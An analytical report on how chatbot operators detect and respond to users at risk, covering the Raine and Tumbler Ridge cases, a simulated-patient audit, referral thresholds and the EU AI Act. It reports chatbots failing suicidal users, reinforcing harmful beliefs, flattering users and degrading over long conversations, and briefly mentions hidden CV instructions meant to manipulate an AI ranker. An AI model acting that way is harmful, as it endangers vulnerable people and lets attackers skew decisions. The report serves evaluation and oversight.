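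With the full transcripts, anyone could count how many flagged messages led to a referral and read what ChatGPT wrote after the others, which would settle part of this dispute. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats, and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion of them sealed.

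### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which conceded two relevant faults. The first was that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The second was that some content had got past OpenAI's blocks, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was.

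These faults need different fixes. If a classifier ranks messages well but scores them too low, the operator can lower the threshold, as with ShieldGemma. A model whose behaviour gets worse over a long conversation needs better training or an outside check that does not get worse with it, so self-assessment is a doubtful choice.

The Raines' lawyers also cite a figure from the documentation for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had passed 100% of a single-prompt test on self-harm instructions, but it passed 73.5% of a newer test with several turns. The lawyers attribute the difference to longer conversations. Some of it may come from harder questions, since the two tests used different questions.

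Shortly after the suit, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and introduce parental controls within a month. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that replies falling short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common across a range of mental health topics. This is a relative reduction, so if 10% of replies fell short before, 2% to 3.5% would still fall short.

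According to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*, parents can now receive safety notifications about their teenagers, and the company is testing its models on simulated long conversations about mental health. The change that best fits the Raine allegations is the safety summaries of May 2026, which are notes that carry a warning from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI says that month's updates are meant to recognise risk from subtle or evolving cues.

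In a newer lawsuit, Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, alleges that his 15-year-old son Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026 and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Mathias died in April, after OpenAI had announced the routing to reasoning models and three weeks before it announced the safety summaries. If the allegations are true, the earlier changes were not enough, but it is unclear from them whether the summaries would have made a difference.

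The Habib and Raine cases now belong to the same proceeding. The 2026 court order *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* lists Raine among the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Tech Justice Law, an organisation on the plaintiffs' side, reports in its *Case Update* that the cases came from courts in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' leadership team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

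The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits as of 1 December 2026. A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability law. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

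### A clinical audit with simulated patients

Lawsuits describe individual cases, so they cannot show how often chatbots respond badly to vulnerable people. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measures this by having a language model play the patient. Three clinical psychiatrists on the research team wrote the patient profiles and chose the 13 aspects of risk the audit is based on. These include failing to respond properly to self-harm, reinforcing harmful beliefs and encouraging dependence on the chatbot.

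Each profile combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all 30 profiles against nine chatbots, three times each, for a total of 810 conversations and 6,329 turns. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on every aspect of risk, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual turns.

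To validate the scores, the team recruited 27 doctors from the UK and the US, who gave 488 ratings of single exchanges without knowing the model's scores. The doctors' ratings correlated with the model's at 0.49 and with each other's at only 0.41. The model therefore agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a low standard. Only ten doctors named a specialty, and none of them was a psychiatrist. The team also adjusted the ratings for each doctor's general strictness before calculating the correlations, so the correlations support the model's ranking of exchanges but can't be used to set a threshold.

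Agreement was better for whole conversations. A psychiatrist who helped build the audit scored a third of them and matched Claude Opus 4.5 fairly closely, with an agreement of 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scores from a second model, GPT-5.2, correlated with Claude's at 0.91. However, two language models could miss the same things, and the psychiatrist had helped define the scoring criteria.

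Concerning behaviour was common and increased as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Newer models generally did better than older ones, apart from xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour, 1.02 out of 10, but it also played the patients and judged the turns. Its score rose to 1.9 when GPT-5 did both jobs instead. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge does not explain Claude's lead. The lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain because they compare that 1.9 with another chatbot's 3.02 from the more lenient Claude-based audit.

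In a further experiment, the team replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one. Later replies scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in the unaltered conversation, and the difference lasted for the five turns the team tracked. The effect is small, but it came from changing a single message, so an early alarm may be more useful than a late one.

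### What a correlation of 0.87 leaves open

The judge in the audit scored each turn statelessly, from only that turn's user message and chatbot reply. The average of a conversation's turn scores still correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation. An operator might take this as proof that averaging separate turn scores is good enough.

Weilnhammer and colleagues warn against part of that reading. They scored each turn in isolation so that a rising score would reflect a change in the chatbot's latest reply, not the effect of rereading a longer transcript. They write that the turn scores therefore cannot show how earlier context changes the meaning of an exchange. For example, if a user writes "I feel so much calmer now", the reply "I'm glad, you deserve some peace" is kind after a week of worry about an exam, but it misses a possible warning sign after a week of suicidal messages.

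A strong overall correlation can hide such cases. The nine chatbots ranged from almost uniformly safe to broadly concerning, and any sensible score will give a safe chatbot's conversations lower risk scores than an unsafe one's, which alone raises the correlation. A better test would compare conversations whose individual turns look alike but whose histories differ. Weilnhammer and colleagues leave scoring with context to future work because it would take many more calls to a model that can read long transcripts.

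Averages also hide single high-risk turns. A conversation with seven turns that score 2 and one that scores 10 has the same average, 3, as a conversation with eight turns that score 3, but an operator would want to treat them very differently.

The paper's discussion section describes this kind of harm as "largely invisible" to filters that check single responses. That seems to conflict with the 0.87, since the turn scores came from single exchanges, but both can be true if the harm consists of many mildly bad replies. Eight replies that each score 4 would never trigger a filter set at 7, but their average would show a worse conversation than eight replies that each score 1.

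The audit is even less useful for deciding whether someone like Adam Raine was in danger, because it scores the chatbot's behaviour and not the user's condition. A chatbot could get the best possible score for its responses to a person in acute danger. Weilnhammer and colleagues state that they designed the audit to compare models, not to predict individuals' risk. Its conversations also stop at ten turns, whereas Adam's went on for months.

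### Classifiers built to detect a crisis

Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. This small model scans active conversations for moments when a person might benefit from further support. When it flags one, a banner shows ways to reach a trained professional, such as the 988 Lifeline in the US and Canada or the Samaritans in the UK. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the helpline list.

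The classifier deliberately flags fiction about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts, so flagging a novelist who is in no danger is correct by Anthropic's definition. This broad target is reasonable when the response is as mild as a banner, but it would be a bad target for a classifier that alerted a relative.

Anthropic's description of this classifier does not include a recall or false positive rate. Anthropic does report how often its models reply appropriately about suicide and self-harm, but this does not measure the classifier's accuracy. The table shows these percentages for models that were current in late 2025 and one predecessor.

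| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Conversations of several turns | Real conversations continued midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |

The three models perform almost equally well on single messages, but the oldest does much worse on longer conversations. An operator who tested only single messages would have had no reason to replace it. The last column shows a hard test, in which the model had to take over conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. The tests ran without the standing instructions that Claude receives on Claude.ai and without the banner, so they don't measure the protection users of the site get.

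The only performance figure for a general moderation API in the Raine filings is a claim, cited from OpenAI's documentation, that its API detects self-harm with up to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, which is almost meaningless when the thing to detect is rare. If 1,000 of a million messages concerned self-harm, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. One that missed half of the 1,000 and wrongly flagged 0.15% of the other messages would be 99.8% accurate.

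Even a proper recall figure for such an API would be hard to compare with one for a clinical tool. A screening questionnaire asks patients directly whether they have thought about suicide, while a text classifier has to infer this from what a person types. Researchers can check a questionnaire against a full psychiatric interview, but they usually check a classifier against labels people gave the text. A recall of 90% would therefore mean that the questionnaire found 90% of patients at risk, but that the classifier found 90% of messages that looked worrying to a reader. People at risk who never mention it would count as misses for the questionnaire but would not appear in the classifier's figures. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to score a group's chats and then interview the same people.

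### What each error costs

When a chatbot's classifier misses someone in danger, no help arrives and the chatbot keeps answering as if nothing were wrong. The audit suggests that its replies may get worse as the conversation continues. The person may also conclude that telling someone made no difference.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. An unnecessary banner is a small annoyance, although someone who has just lost a friend to suicide may find it cold. Ending the conversation is worse, since a grieving or lonely person loses the conversation they came for. Notifying a parent can do serious harm if the parent is the reason for the distress, and calling the police has its own risks.

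These costs imply a different threshold for each response. Let B be the harm that a response prevents if the person is in danger, and C the harm it does if the person is not. Responding is worthwhile when the probability of danger is higher than

C / (B + C)

Suppose B is 1,000 units of harm. If an unnecessary banner does 1 unit of harm, a banner is worth showing whenever the probability of danger is above 0.1%. If an unnecessary call to a parent does 100, a call is worth making only when the probability is above about 9%. The units are invented, but the gap between the thresholds is realistic, and an operator with a single threshold for self-harm will either call too many parents or show too few banners.

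B also changes over time. If a banner has already appeared 100 times, showing it again prevents much less harm, perhaps 10 units instead of 1,000, and the same formula then puts its threshold at about 9% as well. The operator should move to a stronger response at that point, so its software has to count how often it has shown the banner.

The formula requires the probability that a person is in danger, but a moderation score is the model's confidence that a text contains a certain kind of content. To convert the score into that probability, an operator would need to know what happened to many people after their messages were scored. Few operators could collect that information, and most users would not want them to.

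False alarms can also cause the classifier to miss later warning signs. A teenager whose parents get a call after a dark joke may stop joking, or may learn which words trigger the classifier and avoid them. The classifier's recall on that teenager's later messages would then fall.

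## Flagged users and the police: Tumbler Ridge and a Florida arrest

Calling the police is the most drastic response to a high risk score. It may save lives, but it can do serious harm if the danger isn't real. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user over violent conversations but did not report her to the police, and in February 2026 she killed eight people in Canada. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a Florida user who had written that she would attack a sheriff's office, and she now faces a felony charge. Software flagged both users, so a test of the classifiers would count both cases as successes, even though people's decisions afterward led to different outcomes.

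### A ban without a report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, injured around two dozen other people, and killed herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the account. Staff then reviewed it and decided that she had broken OpenAI's rules, but they found no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify referring her to the police. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that she had described gun violence scenarios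 and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police.

OpenAI's standard for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. To explain the high standard, OpenAI told Global News that police turning up unannounced can distress a young person and their family (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, 2026). It also cited privacy, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

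If "imminent" means days or weeks, the decision looks defensible, because the attack was eight months away. But a company that reviews a case only once will rarely do so just before an attack. It would have to keep monitoring the user, and the ban made that harder. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed, and the company found it only after the attacker's name became public.

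It is disputed whether the reviewers thought the case fell short of the standard. Seven victims' families sued OpenAI in April 2026, and *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports 30 further complaints in September from people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the user a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved, and denied that public relations played any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral. If they did, the people trained to apply the standard thought the case met it, and someone else made the final decision. British Columbia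 has also sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026).

A referral might not have prevented the attack, since the police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. But the police didn't have the ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI presumably didn't know about the visits. The best argument for a referral is that it would have let the police consider both.

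### What OpenAI changed and what Canadian officials wanted

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago". Staff can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company would have reported the account under these criteria. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

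The claim that OpenAI would report the same account today is not very informative, because everyone now knows what the user went on to do. It would help to know how many other accounts OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria, but O'Leary gives no figure.

Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer repeated questions about the date of the change. A date "several months" before 26 February suggests that the new criteria were in place before the shooting. If so, OpenAI apparently never applied the looser rule to an old case that met it. Any operator that loosens a standard should recheck its earlier flags.

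*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for referral to the RCMP. Solomon said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this.

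British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wanted a national minimum threshold for reporting, arguing that companies cannot be trusted to set their own. The federal government's digital safety bill, C-34, is weaker. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require social media services to disclose their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person, and how many notifications they made. A company with no criteria could therefore comply by saying so. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* describes a similar duty for chatbots.

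The bill would leave room for a stricter standard. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* reports that the new regulator could issue guidance on when services should contact the police. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, still thought the legislation fell short of what the province wanted. The bill was not yet law on 19 November, when a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

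### A diary entry in Florida

On 26 September 2026 a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. She mentioned a new gun in a message the next day, according to the arrest report described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that Claude's safety systems flagged the entry, and a human reviewer judged the threat credible and reported it. Deputies detained her at home without incident. The charge carries up to 15 years in prison, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*.

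According to the arrest report, a search for key phrases triggered the flag, which sounds cruder than the self-assessment Anthropic has described. Tom's Hardware found no comment from the company on the case, so it is unclear which system raised the flag.

The woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. She denied that she meant to carry out an attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, a Polish report based on TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026). The court appointed a public defender and scheduled her arraignment for 2 November.

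Her best defence may be the wording of Florida Statute 836.10, which covers a threat sent or posted "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A paper diary in a drawer would presumably not qualify. Her message to Claude is harder to classify, because she wrote it to software but Anthropic's staff could read it, and one of them did. If their access is enough, the monitoring that uncovered the threat also helped make it a crime. An earlier case did not settle the question, because the defendant pleaded guilty. OpenAI reported the Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend, and he received eight years' probation on charges under the same statute.

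Anthropic publicly justifies such reports as an emergency exception to its usual confidentiality. Protos criticises the company for using its "sole discretion" to hand a customer's messages to the police. The criticism is partly fair, since the reviewer's judgement alone determined whether a private conversation led to a visit from deputies. But if an attack had followed, it would have been hard to defend a reviewer who had read about a named target and a new gun and not reported it.

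### The decision after the flag

Companies use different standards for contacting the police, and their wording varies even within one company.

| Source of the standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | An imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others |
| OpenAI, by February 2026 | The same risk, but the user need not have discussed target, means and timing |
| Anthropic's privacy policy, September 2026 | A good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property |
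| Anthropic's report on government requests, late 2025 | A danger of death or serious physical injury |
| Bill C-34, for disclosure of criteria only | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious bodily harm to another person |

A threat to burn down an empty warehouse could meet the standard in Anthropic's privacy policy but not the one in its report on government requests. The standards may differ because the report covers emergency requests from the police, not referrals that Anthropic makes on its own.

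The two outcomes do not prove that Anthropic is quicker than OpenAI to call the police. The Florida messages named a target and mentioned a weapon, so they might have met even OpenAI's 2025 standard. BetaKit reported in March that OpenAI had not shared the Tumbler Ridge conversations with the public or the Canadian government, so outsiders could not compare them with the Florida messages.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps between a flag and a referral to the police. Trained staff first read the flagged conversation in context, along with any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. Investigators assess escalated cases against structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

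Every step loses some of the dangerous users. Suppose 100 users are dangerous, the classifier flags 90 of them, reviewers escalate 60% of those, and investigators refer half of the rest:

100 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 27

The classifier's recall is 90%, but the company reports only 27 of the 100. Raising recall to 99% would bring the total to about 30. If investigators instead referred 90% of the cases that reached them, the total would be about 49, though they would also refer more harmless people. In this example, a vendor's recall figure measures the step with the least room for improvement.

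Operators can also measure the human steps by sending some cases to two reviewers who work separately and checking how often they agree. Trained investigators should agree more often than the raters in the *Farsight* study did. Operators could slip invented cases into the queue, some plainly dangerous and some harmless, and see how reviewers handle them. These checks would measure whether reviewers apply the standard consistently, but not whether the standard identifies people who would go on to attack someone.

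### Why outcomes are a poor check

Checking who goes on to commit violence hardly works as a test of that, because attacks are so rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom will carry out an attack this year. Its classifier and staff together refer nine of the ten to the police and wrongly refer 1 in 100,000 of the others.

- Correct referrals: 9.
- Wrong referrals: about 1,000.
- Precision: 9 / 1,009, or about 0.9%.

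Police would visit about 110 harmless people for every real attacker. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each visit does and how many attacks the visits prevent. For half the referrals to be correct, the process could wrongly refer only about one in 11 million harmless users.

With ten attackers a year, the recall figure is also very uncertain. Catching nine out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval for true recall of about 56% to almost 100%. A precise estimate would take many years of data, and by then the models, the users and the criteria would all have changed.

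A referral can also change the outcome used to judge whether it was correct. Suppose police visits prevent six of the nine attacks. The records would then contain three attacks by people the company referred and one by a person it missed. Recall calculated from those records would be 75% instead of 90%, and precision would be 0.3% instead of 0.9%. If the visits prevented all nine, recall would appear to be zero, because the only recorded attack would be the one the company missed. If the woman arrested in Florida never attacks anyone, it may be because she was harmless or because the arrest stopped her.

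Researchers usually deal with this problem through randomisation, but no company could choose at random which apparent mass shooters to report. The review that Solomon requested would offer a partial substitute. The police did not intervene, at least not at OpenAI's prompting, with the people the company flagged but did not report over the past year. What happened to those people would show roughly how often such a flag comes before violence, though the bans may have changed what some of them did, and there may have been no other attacks to count.

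If the police find a weapon and a written plan, they have much better evidence than a message alone. Finding nothing proves little, though, because some attackers plan very little in advance.

### The privacy objection

TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* sets out several objections to reporting users. The civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes argues that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist writing about a murder from someone planning one. He thinks that identifying a credible threat requires looking for patterns of behaviour across several sessions. Reducing false alarms this way would worsen the privacy problem, because it would mean keeping and analysing more of everyone's conversations.

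Therapists must warn potential victims of credible threats, but Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, points out that they are licensed and trained to assess those threats, unlike AI companies. She also warns that biased training data could lead monitoring tools to flag minority groups more often. People may also stop talking to chatbots about dark thoughts if they expect the police to hear of them. Many of these people are no danger to anyone, and some may have nobody else to tell.

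OpenAI replies that only trained reviewers read flagged conversations, and that they work in secure systems, have limited access to user information and are bound by confidentiality rules. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user, and users can appeal. RMF24 reports that Anthropic generally requires a legal basis, such as a warrant or subpoena, before it gives user data to the authorities, except in emergencies.

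These replies address who reads the conversations, but not how often the reviewers are wrong. An appeal cannot undo a police visit, even if it restores the user's account. The companies could partly answer the objection by publishing how many users they refer to the police and how many of those referrals the police consider well founded. No court has clearly told either company what to do. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, notes that current law does not treat a chatbot and its user as having the special relationship that a therapist has with a patient. This makes it hard to hold a company liable for failing to warn.

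### Warnings, pauses and shorter queues

Most flags should lead to a much milder response than a call to the police. Milder responses are also easier to test, because a company can ethically show a warning to half of the flagged users and compare them with the other half.

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, built a browser extension to test warnings in ordinary use. It sends each new message and reply, with some of the recent conversation, to a language model from a different company than the chatbot's. This avoids the objection that a model may miss its own mistakes. The extension never blocks anything, but if the outside model finds a problem, a small label appears below the reply. Clicking on the label shows the type of problem, the risk level and a short explanation, and the extension highlights the relevant words in the conversation.

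Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the extension for two weeks while the team collected usage logs, surveys and feedback on individual warnings. Nearly all reported greater awareness of potential harms from AI, and participants found the tool useful and minimally disruptive. Greater awareness did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in behaviour, though one participant reported putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how many replies were flattering.

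The study is only indirect evidence about dangerous users. Most of the 14 kinds of problem the extension checks for concern the chatbot's conduct, such as flattery or overconfidence, not the user's intentions. A warning that hardly changes the behaviour of willing volunteers seems unlikely to stop someone who wants to hurt people, though it may still help someone who has drifted into a bad conversation without noticing. Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. The 100 referrals in OpenAI's account of the Raine case raise the same problem.

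A temporary suspension is a stronger response, and the company can reverse it. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced one for users who try to obtain or create sexual material involving children. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that ChatGPT removes the conversation, suspends access for 24 hours, and shows a warning that points to specialist support. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, account closure and a report to the police. The Indian Express reports that child protection groups and a university researcher helped design the warning.

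A user paused by mistake loses a day's access, which is far less serious than a police visit. A pause also leaves the user with the same account, so later flags add to the same history. After a ban, a user who opens a new account may start with a clean record, as happened before Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has not reported whether the pause changes what users do.

A score can also determine which cases reviewers examine first, without affecting the user. This use is the least demanding for a classifier, because the scores only have to rank cases well and need not be calibrated. At the same time, OpenAI released an image classifier that scores possible child sexual abuse material for reviewers. Unlike tools that match known images, it can detect new ones, including those made with AI. In early evaluations, it sent reviewers 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing system while finding about the same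 number of abusive ones.

OpenAI also reports that the new system's flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this follows from the same result. If the old system flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520, including the same 100, and precision would rise from 10% to about 19%. At a minute per image, reviewers would save eight hours. The comparison leaves out any abusive images that both systems missed, so the classifier's recall remains unknown.

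## The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

The disputes over Tumbler Ridge and the Florida arrest are about what people did with a flag, whereas the EU's AI Act addresses how accurate the software must be. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a number, and the technical standards that might do so are mostly unfinished. An operator with a risk classifier inside a high-risk system will therefore need a good deal of evidence about the classifier and will have to decide for itself what counts as good enough.

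### The purpose decides, not the prompt

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the first is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product must undergo an outside assessment. These products, listed in Annex I, include medical devices and lifts. The second is AI used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement.

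An assistant built on a language model and sold to employers to interview job applicants by chat and rank them is high-risk before anyone uses it, because Annex III covers systems intended to filter applications and evaluate candidates. If the software sends each applicant's messages to an outside moderation API, the scores it returns do not affect this classification, whether one applicant's threat scores 0.99 or every message for a year scores below 0.01. A story-writing chatbot is not on the list, even if users regularly send it murder scenes.

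Some systems with an Annex III use are exempt from the duties because they don't materially influence decisions, for example because they only convert CVs to a common format. According to the European Commission, a system that recommends candidates cannot use this exception because its recommendations directly affect who is referred to employers. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even when a person makes the final choice. The exception is never available to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their likely performance at work, as the assistant does.

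A classifier can also be high-risk in its own right. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law passed in July 2026 and known as the omnibus, narrowed the definition of a safety component to components that are intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people. A self-harm classifier in a clinic's app seems to fit this definition. If the app is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the classifier would be high-risk because of its purpose, however rarely it flags anything.

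For now, the Commission's guidelines are mainly useful for predicting how national regulators will apply the Act. The draft came out on 19 May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was planned for the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it expects national regulators to follow them.

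### Dates as of December 2026

The omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
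| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of tying them to the publication of standards.

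A private employer's assistant that is already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a change to a third-party classifier counts. An upgrade like the one that greatly changed OpenAI's recall on cybersecurity requests could alter which applicants get flagged, but the company selling the assistant would not have changed its own design and might not notice.

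### Risk management and logging

Article 9 requires the provider, here the company that sells the assistant, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance. The provider must consider the moderation API both as a way to reduce risk and as a source of it. The API can help stop the assistant from continuing as normal when an applicant mentions suicide, but a false flag can cause an applicant to lose out on a job.

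Suppose the assistant ends an interview when any message is flagged, 10,000 harmless applicants send 12 messages each, and the API wrongly flags 0.5% of messages. If errors are independent, about 5.8% of applicants (1 − 0.995^12), or about 580 people, lose their interview. These applicants are unlikely to be a random sample. A woman who ran a domestic violence shelter has to write about violence to describe her work, and a man explaining a gap in his CV may have to mention an eating disorder.

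Article 9 therefore calls for measuring recall on the kinds of messages applicants write, and false positive rates by occupation and by groups protected under discrimination law. The provider chooses the metric and threshold, and judges whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". A provider could meet the requirement for a metric defined in advance by choosing F1 on a public benchmark and setting a target that its vendor already meets.

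Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how the system works. For the classifier, a useful record of each call would include the score, the threshold, the model version, the resulting action and any failure to respond. Comparing the number of calls with the number of messages would expose a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

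The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. A recruitment system that logged only its classifier's flags might comply, but nobody could estimate from those logs how many harmful messages the classifier missed, because that requires a sample of the unflagged messages.

### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, avoid over-relying on it, override it and stop it. If a recruiter sees "violence: 0.62" beside an applicant's name and takes it to mean a 62% chance that the applicant is violent, the recruiter has misinterpreted a score for the text, and the provider has designed the screen badly.

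The provider could get the best evidence by mixing invented false flags into the recruiters' queue and counting how many they overturn. If the 580 applicants above went to a recruiter instead of being cut off, and the recruiter deferred to the software in a third of cases, nearly 200 would still lose their chance. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no required level of agreement between reviewers. It requires a second person to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification. Reviewing flags also doesn't catch the messages the software misses, because they never reach a recruiter.

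### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in its accompanying instructions. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a published score. But the declared figure might cover only how well the assistant ranks applicants and omit the moderation step. Accuracy in the ordinary statistical sense would also provide little information about rare harms.

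For robustness, the provider should have evidence of what happens to an interview when the API is down and whether results hold in every language that applicants use. For cybersecurity, it should test the system against attacks, because Article 15 covers inputs designed to make a model err. Applicants have a motive to attack the system, since a hidden instruction in a CV might move them up the ranking. A moderation API built to spot abuse probably won't notice such an instruction, so the provider would need a separate check and a test of that check. Testing single messages would also miss attacks spread over several turns. The Act leaves these choices open and does not define an "appropriate" level of resistance. It asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks but does not require it to adopt one.

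### What the moderation vendor owes

Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and any company that supplies a component or service for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. For a moderation API, that should mean error rates in the provider's field, known weaknesses, and notice before the model changes. Under the omnibus, breaches of this duty can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

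The article does not list what the agreement must contain, so bargaining power matters. A start-up with 12 employees is unlikely to get private test results from OpenAI for a free service. The exemption for free and open-source components doesn't cover that service, because its API is free of charge but closed.

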